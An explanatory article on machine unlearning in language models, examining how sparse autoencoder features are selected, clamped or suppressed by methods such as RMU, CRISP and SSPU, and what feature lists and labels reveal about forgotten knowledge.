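# What suppressed sparse autoencoder features reveal about what a model was made to forget

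## What does it mean to make a model forget, and what is a suppressed feature?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or its activity while it runs, so that it no longer shows some chosen piece of knowledge. A language model's answers about viruses or a novelist come from billions of numerical weights, most of which also serve other purposes, so an engineer can't just delete an entry from a file. Unlearning is therefore imprecise, and its results are hard to inspect.

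A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that gives a partial view of a model's internal activity by splitting it into features, many of which people can name. One feature may respond to text about natural selection, another to computer code. An unlearning intervention makes some features less active. Researchers can list those features by name and ask what they show about the knowledge the intervention targeted, the knowledge it damaged by accident, and the knowledge still in the model. The answer depends a good deal on what "forget" and "suppressed" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

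### Why anyone wants a model to forget

The demand for making models forget comes partly from law and partly from safety concerns. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, cites it alongside the New York Times lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of training models on its articles. The safety concern is that a model that has learned a lot about virology or computer security might help someone cause harm. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users find ways around the refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the knowledge stays safer even when its refusals fail.

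The clean solution would be to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted texts. Ren and colleagues treat that retrained model as the ideal, whose output probabilities the unlearned model should match as closely as possible. Retraining a large model for every request is impractical, so the ideal mostly serves to define successful unlearning.

Methods that start from an existing model need two sets of examples. The forget set contains texts or questions that represent what the model should lose, and the retain set contains those that represent what it should keep. Training aims to change the model's behavior on the forget set and preserve it on the retain set. Both sets are samples, so the outcome depends on how well someone chose them. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model reciting particular songs and books, where the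 requester cannot know which training documents contribute to the recitation. Forget sets assembled by matching words or exact phrases often suppressed the recitation only weakly. A forget set built with the evaluation in mind stopped it almost completely, but also damaged the model's performance on content that nobody had asked it to forget.

### WMDP, MMLU and RMU

The common test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), published by Li and colleagues. It has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It is called a proxy because the questions are close to the dangerous knowledge but do not contain it. Researchers mostly use MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, to check that the rest of a model's knowledge survives. MMLU has 15,908 four-option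 questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. Random guessing scores about 25% on either test, so a good unlearning run should bring the WMDP score down towards 25% and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

Li and colleagues also supplied a method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which has become a standard point of comparison. It works on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of the model produces for one token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. RMU fixes a layer and a random direction u, and then fine-tunes the model with two penalties:

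forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h_new − s·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and the updated model, and s sets the length of the target vector. Training changes the weights of only three layers to minimise the forget loss plus a constant times the retain loss. After training, text on the unwanted subject produces a large, meaningless activation that later layers process poorly, while other text produces roughly the same activations as before.

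On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, RMU lowered the WMDP biosecurity score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The average MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, and the model's scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell steeply, though its scores on college biology and college computer science held up.

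### What a low score leaves open

Suppose a model's WMDP score has dropped to 26%. The knowledge may have been removed from the weights, or it may be retained there without showing in the output. The score is the same either way, because the test records only which of four letters the model gives the highest probability.

A low score can also have causes other than forgetting. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) applied RMU to gemma-2b-it, a small open model. It then answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. A model that always answered "A" would score about 25% on any test with evenly spread answers, whatever its weights contained. Guessing also makes the score before unlearning less reliable. The unaltered model got 560 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions right, but only 172 right in all 24 possible orderings of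 the options. Farrell and colleagues measured unlearning only on those 172, since a model cannot unlearn an answer it only guessed.

A model may also fail because it has largely stopped working on the subject. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a language model that writes by filling in masked text step by step, to weaken its activity along directions associated with cybersecurity. Its WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 43.0% to 26.8%, close to chance, and its MMLU score fell from 64.6% to 60.3%. When the model had to write its own answers to 100 cybersecurity prompts, 91 were empty. The two benchmark scores alone would have suggested fairly selective forgetting with a moderate loss on MMLU.

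Free-text scores can mislead as well. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports failures on TOFU, a benchmark for forgetting private content, in which the model's replies still contained the private facts in other words, even though the score for the probability of the original answers had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the score for word overlap with them from 1.00 to 0.20. Forgetting can also depend on the language of the question. In tests on Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting often carried over to closely related languages but could weaken substantially in more distant ones or in another script. If the knowledge had been fully removed from the weights, changing the language would not bring it back.

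Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion, with some reservations. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the activations for the same input before and after unlearning. They pointed in almost the same direction through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. The paper concludes that unlearning had mainly altered the last steps towards the output and had left the encoding of the sensitive knowledge largely intact. This is plausible, though two long vectors can be very similar overall and still differ in the small component that carries a fact. The finding also may not hold for other unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examined 12 methods on four models and found that methods with similar forgetting in behaviour could change the models' internals in substantially different ways.

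Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. After RMU, the probes did barely better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But RMU works by scrambling the activations that probes read, so a failed probe is weak evidence about the weights. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which alters only three layers, perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

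Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by this distinction. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge, mostly by running the usual training objective in reverse on the forget set. Suppression-intended methods are meant only to change the output, so the model may still encode the knowledge. They place RMU in the suppression group, together with methods that edit sparse autoencoder features, and note that the reversed-training methods may also achieve only suppression in practice. Whether suppression is enough depends on the motive for unlearning. It may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but a legal duty to erase data may require removal. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), puts a level between suppression and removal, at which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable.

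Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, layer by layer, would be a better check than any output score. However, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) notes that this requires a new training run for every unlearning request, and uses sparse autoencoders instead.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An activation h is a list of numbers, 4,096 in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and a single number seldom means anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, which has an encoder and a decoder.

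The encoder turns the activation into a list of strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a vector of learned offsets, and σ a function that sets most entries to zero. The entry z_j is the strength of feature j on this token. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

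ĥ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

The vector d_j is the direction of feature j, and b_dec is another learned offset. The sum ĥ approximates h, and the difference e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. This error contains whatever the model uses that the dictionary's features don't capture.

Nobody tells the network what its features should be about. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z_1| + |z_2| + …)

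The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and the other term penalizes the total strength of the features, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation from few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Many newer sparse autoencoders replace the strength penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. Seo and Kim kept 32 strengths per token out of a dictionary of 65,536 features. The dictionary has sixteen times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and many overlap slightly.

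After training, a feature is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is strongest, and describe what those passages have in common. Feature 9163 in one of the dictionaries that Farrell and colleagues trained was strongest on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its strength reached 10.88 on the biosecurity texts and 2.6 on general web text. Because there are thousands of features to label, researchers often have a language model write the descriptions, as in *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025). Some use existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) did.

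### Clamping a feature

Once a feature has a direction, one can intervene on it. Clamping sets the strength of a chosen feature j to a fixed value c_j while the model runs, whatever the encoder computed. All other features and the reconstruction error stay as they were, so the new activation is

h' = h + Σ (c_j − z_j) d_j

with the sum running over the chosen features only. The model's later layers receive h' in place of h.

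An example in two dimensions shows what this does. Let the directions be d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the strengths 4 and 2, the error (0.1, −0.2), and the offset b_dec zero. The activation is then

h = 4·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, −0.2) = (5.3, 1.4)

Suppose feature 1 represents the unwanted subject. Setting it to zero, which researchers call zero ablation, subtracts 4·(1, 0) and gives h' = (1.3, 1.4). Feature 1 is now off, but the activation still has a component of 1.3 along d_1. Feature 2 contributes 1.2 of this because its direction overlaps with d_1, and the error contributes the other 0.1. A later layer that reads the activation along d_1 will still receive a signal. Cancelling it exactly would require setting feature 1 to −1.3.

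Clamping the feature to −10 gives h' = (−8.7, 1.4). The signal along d_1 changes sign and grows in magnitude. The new activation is also 14 units from the original, which was only about 5.5 units long, and the later layers may never have received a similar activation in training. If the model then gives a wrong answer, the cause may be the lost signal or the size of the change.

Farrell and colleagues saw both regimes in a real model. They took a biosecurity question that gemma-2b-it answered correctly with a probability above 0.99 and clamped feature 9163 to lower and lower values. Clamping it to zero had no noticeable effect. Between −10 and −15, the probability of the right answer began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99, while its predictions on ordinary web text had hardly worsened. A model that simply lacked the fact would not be expected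 to be so confident in a wrong answer. The two-dimensional example suggests one reason why clamping to zero was too weak, though in a real model other features may also carry the same information.

Implementations differ in two details that affect the side effects. Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature only on tokens where it was already active, so text that did not activate the chosen features passed through unchanged. In the version Ren and colleagues describe, the decoder's output replaces the activation entirely, which discards the reconstruction error e. In the example, the clamp to −10 would then give (−8.8, 1.6). This is only a small difference, but the procedure discards e on every token it processes, including those with nothing to suppress.

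### Three senses of "suppressed feature"

In the plainest sense, a suppressed feature is one that someone clamps, or holds down, while the model runs. The list of suppressed features therefore reflects the researcher's choices, made by rules that differ from study to study. Clamping does not change the weights, and Farrell and colleagues state that the weights still contain the original knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026) similarly warns that methods that intervene only at run time may silence the output but leave the underlying representation intact. A clamp can still be useful when people reach the model only through a company's servers, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without it.

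Other methods suppress features through training. CRISP, Ashuach and colleagues' method, selects features that respond much more to the forget set than to the retain set. It fine-tunes the model until those features are weak on forget-set text, with a penalty for drifting on the retain set. No clamp is needed afterwards, and Ashuach and colleagues call the result persistent. But persistence is weaker than removal. CRISP trains with LoRA, which adds small matrices to a frozen model, and Ren and colleagues hold that a method that leaves the original weights frozen cannot truly erase what they contain.

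The term also covers features that are weaker after an unlearning method that did not use features, such as RMU. Here the list of suppressed features is a measurement, and it can include features the researchers did not expect. *Reviving Your MNEME* obtained such lists with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together so that their features can be compared. As the share of material to forget rose from 10% to 50%, the features' decoder weights shrank. The paper interprets this as a sign that features of the base model were "progressively suppressed or removed". That leaves open which of the two happened, as a low test score also does.

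"Feature suppression" also names a flaw in sparse autoencoders that is unrelated to unlearning. The penalty on feature strengths in the training loss makes the encoder underestimate them. For a single feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the encoder's estimate of the strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the encoder outputs 0.9. The missing 0.1 goes into the reconstruction error, so zero ablation would subtract only 0.9 and leave 0.1 of the feature's own signal in the activation, even if no other feature overlapped with it. A top-k rule has no such penalty and does not shrink strengths in this way.

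## How are the features to suppress chosen, and what does the list show?

A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, and a researcher who wants to suppress a subject has to pick out a few of them. Because reading every label would take too long, researchers run the forget set and the retain set through the unaltered model, record the strength of every feature on every token, and keep the features that respond more to the forget set. The same recordings yield different lists depending on whether researchers compare how often or how strongly the features respond, and whether they compare the two sets by difference or by ratio.

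### Three selection rules

Farrell and colleagues count how often a feature is active and ignore how strong it is. For a feature j and a set of texts D, let

p_j(D) = (tokens in D on which z_j > 0) / (all tokens in D)

They discard every feature whose p_j(retain) exceeds a threshold such as 0.01, rank the remaining features by p_j(forget), and take the top N. A feature that is weakly active on many tokens can outrank one that is strongly active on fewer.

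CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, uses both frequency and strength. Let n_j(D) be the number of tokens in D on which feature j is active, and A_j(D) the sum of its strengths over D. Then

count difference: Δ_j = n_j(forget) − n_j(retain)

strength ratio: ρ_j = A_j(forget) / (A_j(retain) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. CRISP takes the k features with the largest count difference and then drops those with a ratio below 3. A feature that misses the first cut never reaches the ratio test, and nothing fills the places that the test empties. The count difference also assumes that the two sets are about equally long. For biology, Ashuach and colleagues sampled 5,000 abstracts for each set and cut them off at 1,000 characters.

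Seo and Kim subtract mean squares:

s_j = (mean of z_j² over forget tokens) − (mean of z_j² over retain tokens)

Seo and Kim take the 64 highest-scoring features at each of three layers. The score squares activations, so a feature that is twice as strong counts four times as much, which favours rare, intense features. They present this score as inherited from SSPU (SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning), which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025). The published SSPU rule uses the same mean squares but divides the forget value by the retain value instead of subtracting. It then discards features whose ratio is below a chosen percentile and ranks the rest by the forget value alone.

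### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Suppose each set has 10,000 tokens and each feature has a constant strength within a set whenever it is active.

| Feature | Forget set | Retain set | Count difference | Strength ratio | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 tokens at 2 | 50 tokens at 2 | 850 | 18 | 0.340 |
| B | 300 tokens at 8 | 20 tokens at 1 | 280 | 120 | 1.918 |
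| C | 4,000 tokens at 1 | 3,000 tokens at 1 | 1,000 | 1.33 | 0.100 |
| D | 100 tokens at 3 | none | 100 | very large | 0.090 |

The squared gap for A, for instance, is (900 × 2² − 50 × 2²) / 10,000 = 0.34.

Suppose the list can hold two features. Farrell and colleagues' rule discards C, which is active on 30% of the retain tokens, and then picks A (9% of forget tokens) followed by B (3%). CRISP's rule first selects C and A, which have the largest count differences, but C then fails the ratio test, leaving only A. B has a far better ratio than A but is never tested. Ranking by the squared gap gives B and then A. Under the published SSPU rule, the result depends on the percentile. A cutoff that removes only C gives B and A, while a cutoff at the median ratio gives B and D.

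The choice of retain set can matter as much as the formula. Suppose the forget set is about virology, feature A responds to cell biology in general, and the retain set above is ordinary web text. If general biology replaces the web text, and the model and forget set stay the same, A might be active on 700 retain tokens instead of 50. Suppose the other features are as active as before. Farrell and colleagues' rule now discards A and picks B and D, while CRISP's rule picks B alone. A's squared gap falls to 0.08, so the squared-gap rule picks B and then C, which is active on nearly a third of the retain set.

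Studies use different retain sets. Ashuach and colleagues used general biology as the retain set for expert-level virology, while Farrell and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Seo and Kim used Wikipedia text. When the retain set is Wikipedia, a feature for ordinary laboratory biology or everyday programming can look specific to the hazardous subject simply because that topic seldom appears in an encyclopedia.

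### Other ways to draw up the list

Some features are strong on nearly everything, which distorts a plain subtraction. According to *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), SAeUron, an unlearning method for image generators, divides each feature's average strength by the total over all features before subtracting. If the four invented features were the whole dictionary, C would account for 47% of the total on the forget set and 96% on the retain set, so its score would be −0.49, whereas the squared gap gave it a small positive value. B would score 0.28 and A 0.18.

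*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) trains a linear classifier, rather than using a fixed formula, to tell forget answers from retain answers by their feature strengths. It sets the alarm threshold on retain examples so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Each non-zero weight in the classifier corresponds to one feature at one layer, so the weights can serve as a list of features. But they are chosen for detection. If two features always fire together, the classifier needs only one, and the one it leaves out may be just as closely tied to the subject.

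All these rules can only choose among the features that the dictionary has. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to lack good features for narrow targets, such as one author among many. Their argument starts from the training loss. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated components, one for each concept, the reconstruction part of the loss is

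Σ E_j (1 − C_j)

where E_j is the energy of concept j (its average squared length) and C_j is the fraction of that energy that the dictionary captures. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three strongest directions of the background text had about 329 times the energy of the three strongest directions left in the forget text after removing the background. With energies of 329 and 1, capturing one more percent of the background lowers the loss by 3.29, while capturing the target completely lowers it by only 1. The training therefore has little reason to give the target a feature of its own. Zehavi and colleagues call this a stylised account of the incentive and don't claim that a normal sparse autoencoder can never find such a feature.

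Zehavi and colleagues' remedy is to train the dictionary with an additional loss, which makes feature strengths similar across texts about the same author, including paraphrases, and different from those on background text. They report that this did substantially better than ordinary sparse autoencoders on the TOFU benchmark. But if the training pushes the dictionary to contain features for the forget set, finding such features afterwards is weaker evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

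Even without such a deliberate push, the training recipe affects unlearning. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared them on several tests. Unlearning was the most sensitive to configuration, with results varying substantially by amount of data, architecture and sparsity. Some autoencoders trained on much less data still worked well.

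The list also depends on which example texts are sampled. Seo and Kim redrew their example texts at random and selected the features again. Two lists for the same stage of text generation had a Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by all features on either list) of 0.49 to 0.54, so lists of equal length had about two thirds of their features in common. Lists from early and late stages overlapped by only 0.14 to 0.26. A theme that recurs across many listed features is therefore stronger evidence than the presence or absence of any single feature.

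### How CRISP uses its list

Once CRISP has its list, it fine-tunes the model with three losses. The unlearning loss covers tokens t from the forget set and features j on the list:

L_unlearn = average over t and j of (z_j(t) + λ c(t))

Here c(t) is the average strength of all the dictionary's features on token t. The first term pushes down the listed features. The second pushes down each active feature only weakly, because the average covers thousands of features. So the list shows which features the training targeted most directly, but others may weaken too.

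The retention loss is the same as RMU's retain loss. The coherence loss is meant to keep the model fluent when a user raises the topic innocently. It applies the retention formula at the last layer to 20 harmless sentences about the subject, written by a language model. The total loss is 0.01 · L_unlearn + 0.99 · L_retain + 0.01 · L_coherence.

Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method, chose the best on one half of the questions, and reported results on the other half. The retain questions are the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. A language model rated the fluency of each model's texts about biology from 0 to 2.

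| Model | WMDP biology (%) | Retain biology (%) | All of MMLU (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 |
| after RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 |
| after CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 |
| after RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 |
| after CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 |

CRISP brought both models close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered their ordinary biology scores by less than three points. RMU brought Gemma slightly lower but reduced its ordinary biology score by more than six points. This suggests that suppressing selected features does less damage to neighbouring knowledge than scrambling whole activations. On Llama, CRISP's fluency score was better than RMU's but well below the original model's. CRISP's advantage was also smaller in cybersecurity.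 It lowered Llama's score from 40.95% to 29.38%, and all the methods offered similar trade-offs between forgetting and retention.

### Target, benign and shared features

Ashuach and colleagues used labels from Neuronpedia, the public catalogue, to see what the features in layer 24 of Llama and layer 14 of Gemma were about. They sorted the features into three groups. Target features respond mainly to the forget set, benign features mainly to the retain set, and shared features often to both. CRISP's list contains only the target features, but the other two groups help a reader judge how well CRISP separates the subject from related material.

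In Llama, the target group includes features for viral infections in mammals, the spread of infectious disease, and yellow fever. Gemma's target group includes features for viral infections and medical testing, vaccines, and the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on daily life. It also includes two features whose labels, about flowers and financial crises, look out of place. The benign group includes features for the brain and cognitive science, clinical research, and chemical processes in Llama, and for orthopaedic conditions in Gemma. The shared group is mostly formatting, programming and other material that has little to do with biology.

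The selection rule doesn't measure danger, so the list can separate virology from other biology without separating hazardous virology from harmless virology. Vaccines, yellow fever and the social effects of a pandemic, which appear among the labels, are everyday subjects in medicine and public health. They probably made the list because they appear more often in abstracts about expert virology than in abstracts about general biology. The labels therefore support a more modest conclusion than that of Ashuach and colleagues, who conclude that the target features capture harmful biosecurity concepts and that CRISP separates them cleanly from benign ones.

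The shared group also contains some biology. Two of the ten shared features in Gemma have labels about cancer, one about treatment and the other about tumour progression. This is consistent with CRISP's rule, since both sets of abstracts discuss cancer. It also fits one of the sample texts. When asked to continue a sentence about carcinogens, Gemma after CRISP wrote fluently about mutations in DNA, while Gemma after RMU repeated the same sentence about tobacco smoke and asbestos. One continuation is weak evidence, but a feature list makes this kind of prediction possible. Someone worried about side effects could test the model on vaccines first and on cancer later.

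### SSPU and the limits of a long list

Wang and colleagues use the list to define regions of the activation space. They take the decoder directions of the K features at the top of the ranking, whose span they call the relevant subspace, and those of the K features with the lowest forget scores, whose span they call the irrelevant subspace. Training then resembles RMU with two changes. RMU pushes forget-set activations towards a random vector, and SSPU first projects that vector into the irrelevant subspace. SSPU also penalises weight changes that fall outside the relevant subspace:

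L_reg = sum over weights of ‖(I − P)(w − w_0)‖²

where w_0 is the original value of a weight w, I is the identity matrix, and P projects onto the relevant subspace. The idea is to confine the edit to directions that concern the topic.

On Gemma-2-2B-it, SSPU lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 37.59% to 23.91%, compared with 27.13% for RMU, and MMLU fell by only about one point. The cybersecurity score stayed at or below 25% when Wang and colleagues disguised the questions, for example as fiction. Clamping a single cybersecurity feature had lowered the score to 29.94%, but disguising the questions brought it back to between 33% and 42%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SSPU lowered the cybersecurity score from 46.00% to 26.12%, but it also lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 77.33% to 23.35%, which no one would have expected from a list of cybersecurity features.

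The SSPU list is also harder to learn from. It has 1,024 features, too many to examine one by one. As evidence that the relevant subspace represents the topic, Wang and colleagues show that the top features are much stronger on the forget set than the bottom ones. But they had ranked the features by exactly that quantity, so this result was almost certain. They also describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to all the forget-relevant directions, but the construction doesn't guarantee this because it makes directions orthogonal only within each subspace.

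### Do the selected features do better than random ones?

A better test is to suppress features chosen at random, as Seo and Kim did in the LLaDA experiment described earlier. They weakened 64 directions per layer, chosen by the squared gap, at random from the same dictionary, or at random from the whole activation space. The table gives the results at a strong setting.

| Directions weakened | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
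|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.03 | 64.61 |
| Random in activation space | 32.36 | 62.19 |
| Random from the dictionary | 30.23 | 61.69 |
| Selected by squared gap | 26.82 | 60.34 |

The selected directions had the largest effect, so selecting them did make a difference. But random directions in the activation space produced about two thirds of the same drop and almost as many of the empty replies mentioned earlier. The selected directions also lowered MMLU scores the most. Across the range of strengths that Seo and Kim tried, the selected directions did not consistently offer a better trade-off than random ones.

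They repeated the comparison at a gentle setting with three training runs for each condition. The selected directions lowered the cybersecurity score to 41.2% on average, random dictionary directions to 42.5%, and random directions in the activation space to 41.1%, with nearly equal MMLU scores. The selected directions therefore lowered the score more than random dictionary directions did, but not more than random directions in the activation space, so a researcher who reported only one of these controls could conclude either that the selection helps or that it doesn't, depending on the control.

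A large gap does not guarantee selective forgetting, because the score uses the strength z_j, while the training weakens the activation's component along d_j. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, feature 2 alone contributed 1.2 along d_1. A retain token on which only feature 2 is active therefore adds nothing to feature 1's retain score, but its activation still has a component along d_1. Training that weakens that component can damage text on which feature 1 never fires.

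A feature can also respond to a subject without affecting what the model says about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect the text it produces. They point out that activations alone don't fully describe a feature's effect on the output. Every rule in this section that compares activity on the two sets could therefore favour input features.

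Farrell and colleagues tried an alternative that takes the output into account. For each question, they computed the margin m, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus the average of its raw scores for the wrong ones. They then estimated each feature's contribution to the margin:

contribution of feature j = z_j · (∇m · d_j)

The gradient ∇m measures how fast the margin changes as the activation moves in each direction. Farrell and colleagues took the 20 features that contributed most to each question, clamped them to see whether the answer changed, and removed those that caused too many errors on unrelated questions. On gemma-2b-it, the resulting features had slightly fewer side effects than those chosen by frequency. But this method uses the test questions, so it may find features that matter for those questions and not for the subject as a whole. Farrell and colleagues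 write that the best way to select features "remains unclear".

### What the list is evidence of

A list made by any of these rules describes the original model, because the researcher compiles it before changing anything. It shows which of the dictionary's features activate more on the chosen texts than on the comparison texts. Researchers can use it to check the forget set. If a list meant for hazardous virology is full of features for journal formatting, the forget set probably differs from the retain set in style as well as subject, and the intervention will partly target the style.

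The list also gives some idea of how narrowly the intervention was targeted. Features that concern only the unwanted subject suggest a narrow target, while features such as vaccines suggest where harmless knowledge may suffer. But the list is evidence only of what was targeted. The random controls and the collapse of Llama's mathematics score after SSPU show that the damage can spread well beyond what the labels suggest.

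The list cannot show what information the model retains after fine-tuning. CRISP's list would be the same if the fine-tuning had failed or if nobody had run it. Even when the training weakens every listed feature, Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that residual information "may persist in distributed representations", spread over many features that no rule selected.

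## Can the names of the features be trusted, and what do the features miss?

CRISP's list for the biology target in Gemma-2-2B has ten features from layer 14, and half of them would seem off target to someone who read only their labels. Neuronpedia describes feature 4008 as about flowers and their seasonal behaviour, and feature 11127 as about financial crises. When Ashuach and colleagues looked at more of the texts that activate these two features, they found that 4008 also responds to passages on viral replication and infection, and 11127 to reports of poisonings, terrorist attacks and missile alerts. The other three have labels just as far from virology: economic inequality (12333), ongoing processes and commitments (3197), and technical codes or identifiers (13170).

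### A bad label or a mixed feature

Ashuach and colleagues offer two possible explanations and don't choose between them. Neuronpedia's description may be wrong or too narrow, or the feature itself may mix unrelated concepts. If the description is at fault, the list of features is better than it looks. But if the feature is mixed, training that weakens it on virology texts may also change what the model writes about flowers, and that damage would hardly affect an average over MMLU's 57 subjects.

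Ashuach and colleagues also list the output tokens that each feature promotes most, which gives a hint of what it represents. For feature 11127 these are "crisis", "unfolding" and "gestern", the German for "yesterday". They would suit a news report about almost any emergency, including a bank collapse, a poisoning or a missile alert, so the label is probably just too narrow. For feature 4008 the top tokens are fragments of computer code, which fit neither flowers nor viruses. Perhaps the link between flowering seasons and viral replication is life cycles, but that is a guess.

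Testing the features on new texts could distinguish the two explanations. For feature 11127, a researcher would write one broad description, such as "an emergency in the news", and collect reports that fit it but don't resemble the known examples, such as reports of earthquakes and evacuations. If the feature is active on most of them, the broad description is right and the old label was too narrow. If it is active on bank runs and poisonings but not on earthquakes, it more likely mixes separate concepts. The researcher should also suppress the feature and measure the effect on each kind of text, because a feature can be active on a text but have little effect on the model's output.

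### How automatic labelling works and fails

Language models write most feature labels, using example texts on which the feature is active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes how researchers usually check a label, which is to have a second language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The label scores well if the predictions are accurate.

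The examples used to label a feature usually come from the top of its range. Suppose a feature reaches a strength of 10 on flowers and 3 on viruses. The strongest examples will all be about flowers, and so will the label, even if the feature is active on viruses far more often. CRISP's selection rule counts every token on which a feature is active, however weakly, so it can pick a feature for its behaviour on texts that the labelling model was never given.

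Descriptions can also be vague. Tian and colleagues used a prompt to generate texts like a feature's examples, and found that the texts were less likely to activate the feature when the prompt also included its automatic description. They suspect the descriptions were too general.

A feature labelled "viral infection" may be inactive on many texts about viral infection, even if the label accurately describes what its activating texts have in common. The label leaves out the feature's sensitivity, which Tian and colleagues define as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its known examples.

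To measure a feature's sensitivity, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short examples for the feature, without any label, and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate the feature. They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and tested the 2,061 that were common enough and stable enough on short snippets. Most scored well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth.

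The language model's imitations were good, so they don't seem to explain low sensitivity. Human judges compared 62 of the imitations that had failed to activate their feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which kind of text they were rating. They called 79% of these imitations indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

The low rate of 82 in 1,347, about 6%, applies only to features that passed the filters. The filters had removed most of the features in that dictionary, including all the rare ones, and a request to forget something narrow is likely to depend on rare features. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of sparse autoencoder that Tian and colleagues compared.

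Low sensitivity makes clamping less effective. Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature only on tokens where it was already active, so if a feature is active on only half of the relevant passages, the clamp has no effect on the other half.

### What a feature does when it is active

A label made from activating texts describes when a feature is active, but not what would change if someone switched it off. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to infer that effect from the weights, without running any text through the model. They multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for output tokens. The result shows which tokens' scores the feature directly raises. A similar product with the encoder shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature.

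Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group, such as spellings and translations of "your". In Gemma-2-2B, about 24% of features were semantic on the output side, averaged over layers, and the share was higher in the first and last layers than in the middle. The exact percentage means little because Liu and Deng set the cutoffs at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the cutoffs. Feature 4008 comes from layer 14, near the middle of the model, so the code fragments among its top tokens are not unusual and don't show that the feature is meaningless.

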